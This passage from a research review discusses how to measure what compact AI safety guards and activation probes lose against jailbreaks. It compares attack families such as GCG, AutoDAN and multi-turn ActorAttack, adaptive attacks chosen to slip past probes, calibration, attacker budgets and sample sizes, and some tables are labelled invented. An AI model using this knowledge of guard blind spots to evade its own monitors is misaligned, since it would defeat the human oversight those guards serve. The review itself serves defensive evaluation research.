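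He et al. made a related comparison on Llama 3.1, between a probe with 262,000 weights and a version of the model fine-tuned as a classifier with about 90 million added parameters. On a score that emphasises low false-positive rates, both reached about 82% on biological threats. The probe scored 10 points higher than the classifier on chemical threats and 7.5 points lower on a general set of high-stakes conversations.

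These results therefore support very small detectors only where a capable model has already processed the text.

### Fixed wrappers and a forgiving score

Wu and Wei kept the test requests out of the training data, but not the templates and encodings that wrapped them, so the probe could learn how each template or encoding affects the model's activations. A new template might affect them differently, and the reported jailbreak error does not measure how well the probe would handle it.

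An attacker who targets the probe itself can cause more errors. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a different probe on a Llama model against several kinds of adaptive attack. The probe caught every example of two kinds, but only 65% of the variants selected for their low probe scores. Similar results are missing for probes on models of different sizes, so it is unknown whether a larger model's advantage would hold against variants selected this way.

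AUROC can also hide poor performance at very low false-positive rates. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 might catch 95% of harmful prompts with no false alarms, or it might catch none until its threshold is loose enough to flag 5% of harmless ones.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a case close to the second. A probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an injected instruction had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of 38 harmful cases. The two figures are not directly comparable. The AUROC measured how well the probe ranked single attempts, while the false-alarm limit covered ten attempts at each task and so required a stricter threshold. The sample was also just under Gao's minimum of 40 cases.

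Wu and Wei refit their laws to the share of harmful examples missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, on four of the tasks, including jailbreaks. The laws fit about as closely as before, which suggests that larger models help at these rates too. But at the 0.1% rate, a law could fit well even if most of the probes missed nearly every harmful example.

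## How to measure what a compact guard gives up

Measuring what a compact guard gives up requires its recall on plain harmful prompts and its recall under attack, along with the same two figures for a large guard. The guards must be compared at the same false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts they wrongly flag. Few evaluations report this much. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research (the title stands for "systematization of knowledge"), found that 20 of 28 earlier studies judged attacks by their success rate alone. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey, proposed also reporting a guard's false-positive rate and computing overhead.

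### The robustness loss

Give a guard the same harmful requests twice, once in plain form and once under attack. Its robustness loss is

recall on the plain requests − recall on the same requests under attack.

The threshold stays the same in both tests, at the value that gives the chosen false-positive rate. The figures in this table are invented.

| Guard | Recall on plain requests | Recall under attack | Robustness loss |
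|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Small | 91% | 55% | 36 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 25 points | 24 points |

A test on plain requests would show the small and large guards performing almost equally, but under attack the small guard loses 24 points more than the large one, which is the pattern critics suspect.

The loss in recall is easiest to interpret when the two guards start from similar recall. Suppose attacks reduce a large guard's recall from 96% to 88% and a small guard's from 80% to 60%. The small guard loses more points (20 against 8), but its misses only double while the large guard's triple. A guard that caught nothing before the attacks would show no loss at all. A study should therefore publish each guard's recall before and after the attacks. Howe and colleagues deal with part of this problem by counting an attack only if the classifier was right before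 it. By that measure, attacks in this example succeed about 8% of the time against the large guard (8/96) and 25% against the small one (20/80), provided that no attack turns a miss into a catch.

The harmless prompts used to set the threshold should resemble the operator's ordinary traffic. A guard could still look robust by flagging anything in an odd format, so the test also needs harmless requests that use the same kinds of stories, codes and misspellings as the harmful ones. Evaluators should report the false-positive rate on these requests alongside recall under attack.

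### Guard calibration

Running both guards at a threshold of 0.5 does not match them, because the same score can mean different things from different guards. A guard is well calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 0.9. Researchers usually sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

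sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

A guard that is 95% confident in every verdict and right 80% of the time has an error of 15%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks. Several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, but the researchers treat anything above 10% as poor. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's F1 was 92.8, but its calibration error was 34.9%. More recently, *Safety Reconstructed* introduced a guard that compares how well the text fits the label "safe" with how well it fits "unsafe", instead of predicting a one-word verdict. The paper reported a calibration error of 8.75% for this guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

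Improving a guard's calibration does not necessarily make it more robust. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies for poor calibration that Liu and colleagues tested, divides the guard's logits by a constant. This changes its confidence but not the order in which it ranks prompts. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order, so temperature scaling does not change the robustness loss. Calibration matters more to an operator who has to choose a threshold without a large sample of harmless traffic.

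If overconfidence pushes most scores very close to 0 or 1, rounding them creates ties, and no threshold may give the intended false-positive rate. Testers should use the unrounded logits. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues still found recall at a single false-positive rate too noisy, which is one reason they averaged over a range of rates. With 1,000 harmless prompts, for example, the threshold for a rate of 0.1% depends on the one or two highest-scoring prompts.

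### An experiment that isolates size

The cleanest test would take one family of pretrained models, such as Pythia, whose members all learned from the same text. The researchers would turn each size into a guard in four ways:

| | Plain examples only | Plain and attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| A teacher's probabilities | Ordinary distillation | Robust distillation |

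With five sizes and three training runs for each combination, the design requires 60 guards. The runs are repeated because two guards of the same size can differ by chance. With only one guard of each size, adding more test prompts cannot separate that chance difference from an effect of size.

Comparing guards of different sizes within one cell of the table shows the effect of size under that recipe. If the small guard's extra loss is large after ordinary training and vanishes after adversarial training, the small guard had enough capacity but lacked the right training examples. If the extra loss is large only after ordinary distillation, the cause is how the developer shrank the guard.

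The distillation cells also need a control in which the student is as large as its teacher. Without it, we can't tell whether a small student lost robustness because of its size or because of distillation. Students of every size should learn from the same teacher, and the experiment should repeat this comparison with a robust and a non-robust teacher, because the image experiments found that a non-robust teacher passes on no robustness to a student trained only on plain images.

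Under adversarial training, guards of different sizes can't train on exactly the same data. They can share the original requests, but each guard trains on attacks against its own current version. Researchers should also tune the training settings separately for each size, because on images, settings copied from a small network hid some of the benefit of a wide one.

### Equal examples or equal computation

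Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. If a guard with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion each train on 100,000 examples, the large one uses about 13 times as much computation. The small guard would have to train on about 1.3 million examples to use as much.

The result could depend on whether both guards train on the same number of attacked examples or with the same amount of computation. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to become equally robust, so matching the examples favours the large guard, while matching the computation favours the small one.

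Training the small and large guards on the same number of examples makes sense when examples are scarce, as when people have to write the attacks. When a language model can generate examples cheaply, it is fairer to give both guards the same amount of training computation. An operator who will run the guard on billions of messages may not care about matching either one, because running the guard will cost more than training it. That operator would want to train the small guard for as long as it keeps improving.

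Both comparisons can use the same initial training runs. The researchers would first train every guard on the same number of examples, then continue training the small ones until they had used as much computation as the largest, including the computation spent finding attacks. If the extra loss fell from 24 points to 5, most of it came from too little training. If it stayed near 24, limited capacity would be the more likely cause. The continued training should use new examples, because repeating old ones can lead to robust overfitting.

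### Attacks developed against each guard

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected advice from researchers who had broken many defences for image classifiers. They consider a test without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and they assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. In one of their examples, a system fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may succeed.

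To compare guards of different sizes fairly, testers need to develop attacks separately against each one. If they develop attacks on the small guard and replay them on the large one, the small guard will look worse partly because the attacks were fitted to it. Developing them on the large guard would have the opposite effect. A static test, which gives both guards the same prompts, can therefore reverse their ranking.

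An attack may also fail because it is badly designed, as the evaluation of defensive distillation showed. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that the attack's success rate rises with the attacker's budget and approaches 100% once there is no limit on what the attacker may change. Attacks that use the model's gradients should also do better than attacks that don't. They warn that a useless defence could still pass every item on their checklist.

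### Queries or computation

Both guards must face an attacker with the same budget, which can be measured in queries or in computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured both for the Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table reports computation as the average number of operations per prompt, in trillions, at which an attack first succeeds on half of the prompts.

| Attack | Success within ten queries, 0.5 billion | Success within ten queries, 7 billion | Computation, 0.5 billion | Computation, 7 billion | Ratio |
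|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 99% | 94% | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| Prompts that another model rewrites | 99% | 97% | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 |
| GCG | 99% | 73% | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 |

Template attacks need almost the same number of queries against either model, but they take 2.8 times as much computation against the large one. The attacker's computation includes running the target, and the large model takes about 14 times as much computation to run. The extra computation needed to run the large model explains most of the twentyfold difference under GCG.

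Computation is a fair measure of an attacker's budget if attackers have to run their own copy of the guard. If the guard sits behind a company's chatbot, the number of queries is a better measure because that is what limits the attacker. A curve of attack success against budget is more informative than any single point, because attacks on two guards can have similar success rates after ten queries and very different ones after a thousand.

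The number of attempts per request must also match. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing mismatched attack success rates to running a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if the attackers have the same goals and work under the same conditions, and success is defined the same way for both.

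### Withheld attacks and new prompts

A guard trained on one kind of attack may have learned to detect only that kind, so some attack families should appear only in the test. *WARD* (2026), which presents an adversarially trained guard for AI agents that browse the web, comes close to this. It allowed ten attack attempts per example in the test, compared with five in training, and then tested the guard against an attack framework not used in training. The guard held up well in both tests.

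The sources of the prompts matter as much as the kinds of attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset from training in turn and tested on it. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

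Fomin attributes this to the probes having partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. A comparison of guard sizes should therefore withhold whole datasets from training. It should also test newly written prompts, since published ones may be in the training data. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on Young's new ones.

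When a guard checks answers, its score also varies with the chat model that wrote them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 60.0 on answers from Llama 2 and 91.2 on answers from Starling.

### One guard, six attack families

An average over attack families can hide a family that a guard misses almost completely. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on encrypted prompts and compared it with GradSafe, a detector that uses the gradients of the chat model it protects. Across all the detectors in the study, 99.7% of verdicts on encrypted prompts matched the unencrypted ones. The table shows how many attacks each detector missed.

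| Attack family | Prompts or conversations | Llama Guard 3 | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 | 3.0% | 77.0% |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 100 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 1,000 | 33.6% | 59.9% |
| MultiJail (several languages) | 315 | 37.1% | 91.1% |
| DrAttack (disguised requests) | 100 | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| ActorAttack (long conversations) | 600 | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped 97 of 100 GCG prompts and almost none of the conversations. It would rank far above GradSafe in a study that used only GCG, but below GradSafe in one that used only AutoDAN. Min and colleagues give each attack family equal weight, and on that average Llama Guard 3 lets through 38.7%. If each prompt has equal weight, the figure rises to 50.0%, because the conversations outnumber the GCG prompts six to one.

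The results should therefore include the robustness loss for each family and highlight the worst. Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks example by example, which here means counting a request as lost if any attack gets it past the guard. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the requests, so their average success rate is 50%. The combined rate is also 50% if they succeed on the same half, but 100% if they succeed on opposite halves.

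Min and colleagues' results also show why a test of guards should record the guard's own verdict. The chat model gave harmful answers in 16.3% of the ActorAttack conversations without any guard and 16.2% with the guard, so the low rate with the guard could be mistaken for evidence that the guard was effective.

### Who decides what is harmful

An attack on a guard succeeds only if the guard fails to flag the prompt and the prompt is still harmful. An adaptive attack may rewrite a request until it passes, and it may pass because the rewriting removed the harmful part. This could happen more often against a strong guard, because the attacker has to change the request more. Success rates that count every unflagged prompt could therefore hide some of a large guard's advantage.

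Automated judges are a poor remedy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 chat-model answers to attacks, all of which an automated judge had rated harmful. By the paper's counts, the people agreed in only 1,437 cases. Four other judges did little better than chance on average when tested against the human labels. Judges' mistakes especially benefited attacks that produce many candidates and keep the one a judge rates most harmful, because every extra candidate is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

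Two of those four judges were guard models, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3. A guard model is especially bad at judging prompts that got past a related model. If the large Llama Guard 3 judged prompts that got past the small one, it would label any prompt that fooled both as harmless, so the results would not show their shared weakness.

The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. A reported rate of 60% with a precision of 50% becomes 30%. This correction does not count successes that the judge missed, and precision may differ between guards and attack families. People should therefore label a random sample of the successes for each guard and family, without knowing which guard each prompt came from.

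### How many prompts the test needs

If a guard flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below about 0.1%, as long as the prompts are independent samples of the operator's traffic. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no flags would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%.

If a guard flags none of the harmless prompts in a test, the result gives only an upper limit on its false-positive rate. Two guards that both flag nothing could have true rates of 0.1% and 0.001%, so this result doesn't show that they are matched. To match guards at 1%, a tester might use 10,000 harmless prompts, which should produce about 100 flags, give or take 20, so the measured rate would usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. The same relative precision at 0.1% takes 100,000 prompts.

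For attacked prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that for one verdict per prompt comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ².

n is the number of prompts, δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two guards' results. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table uses δ = 0.05, a difference of 5 points.

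| Comparison | V | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall under attack of 80% and 75%, separate requests for each guard | 0.3475 | About 1,090 per guard |
| The same recalls, same requests, guards disagree on 25% of them | 0.2475 | About 780 |
| The same recalls, same requests, guards disagree on 15% of them | 0.1475 | About 460 |
| Robustness loss of 12 points (92% to 80%) and 17 points (91% to 74%), all verdicts independent | 0.508 | About 1,600 |

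Testing both guards on the same requests takes fewer prompts because some requests are hard for every guard, and that shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Measuring the robustness loss takes more requests because it combines four uncertain figures instead of two. The last row is a cautious estimate, since verdicts on the same request are rarely independent. These numbers apply to each attack family separately, so six families need about six times as many attacked prompts. Detecting a gap as large as the invented 24 points takes only about 80 requests.

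Rewordings of one request give less information than the same number of separate requests. If each of 100 requests has ten attacked versions and the correlation between verdicts on versions of the same request is 0.5, the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 180 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). In Miller's data, allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, and handles related prompts by resampling whole questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does both the paired and clustered calculations.

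Many published comparisons are far too small to detect a 5-point difference. When Niloy and Rahaman tested one defence on a chat model, they compared 12 successful jailbreaks out of 20 prompts with 10 out of 20, which they say cannot support a strong claim. With 20 separate prompts in each condition, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 44 points or more.

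### Parts of the design that nobody has carried out

Studies have covered several parts of this design, but no study found so far has combined them for harm detectors.

| Study | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Text classifiers of many sizes, same data, adaptive attacks, with and without adversarial training | Distillation, a fixed false-positive rate, jailbreak prompts |
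| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Jailbreak classifiers of five sizes, same examples, low false-positive rates | Attacks on the classifiers themselves, adversarial training against them, distillation |
| The image experiments on robust distillation | Small and larger students, with and without attacked examples | Text |

No study found so far has compared how much robustness small and large guards lose when both are held to the same low false-positive rate and each faces attacks developed against it. None has trained text guards of several sizes with distillation alone, adversarial training alone, both, and neither. None has included a student as large as its teacher, which would separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. Howe and colleagues compared how many examples and how much computation each model size needed, but only for simpler text classifiers.

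A reduced version would need 12 guards instead of 60, with two sizes, ordinary and robust distillation, and three training runs for each combination. A few hundred requests per attack family would be enough to detect a gap like the one in the invented example, but not a gap of 5 points.
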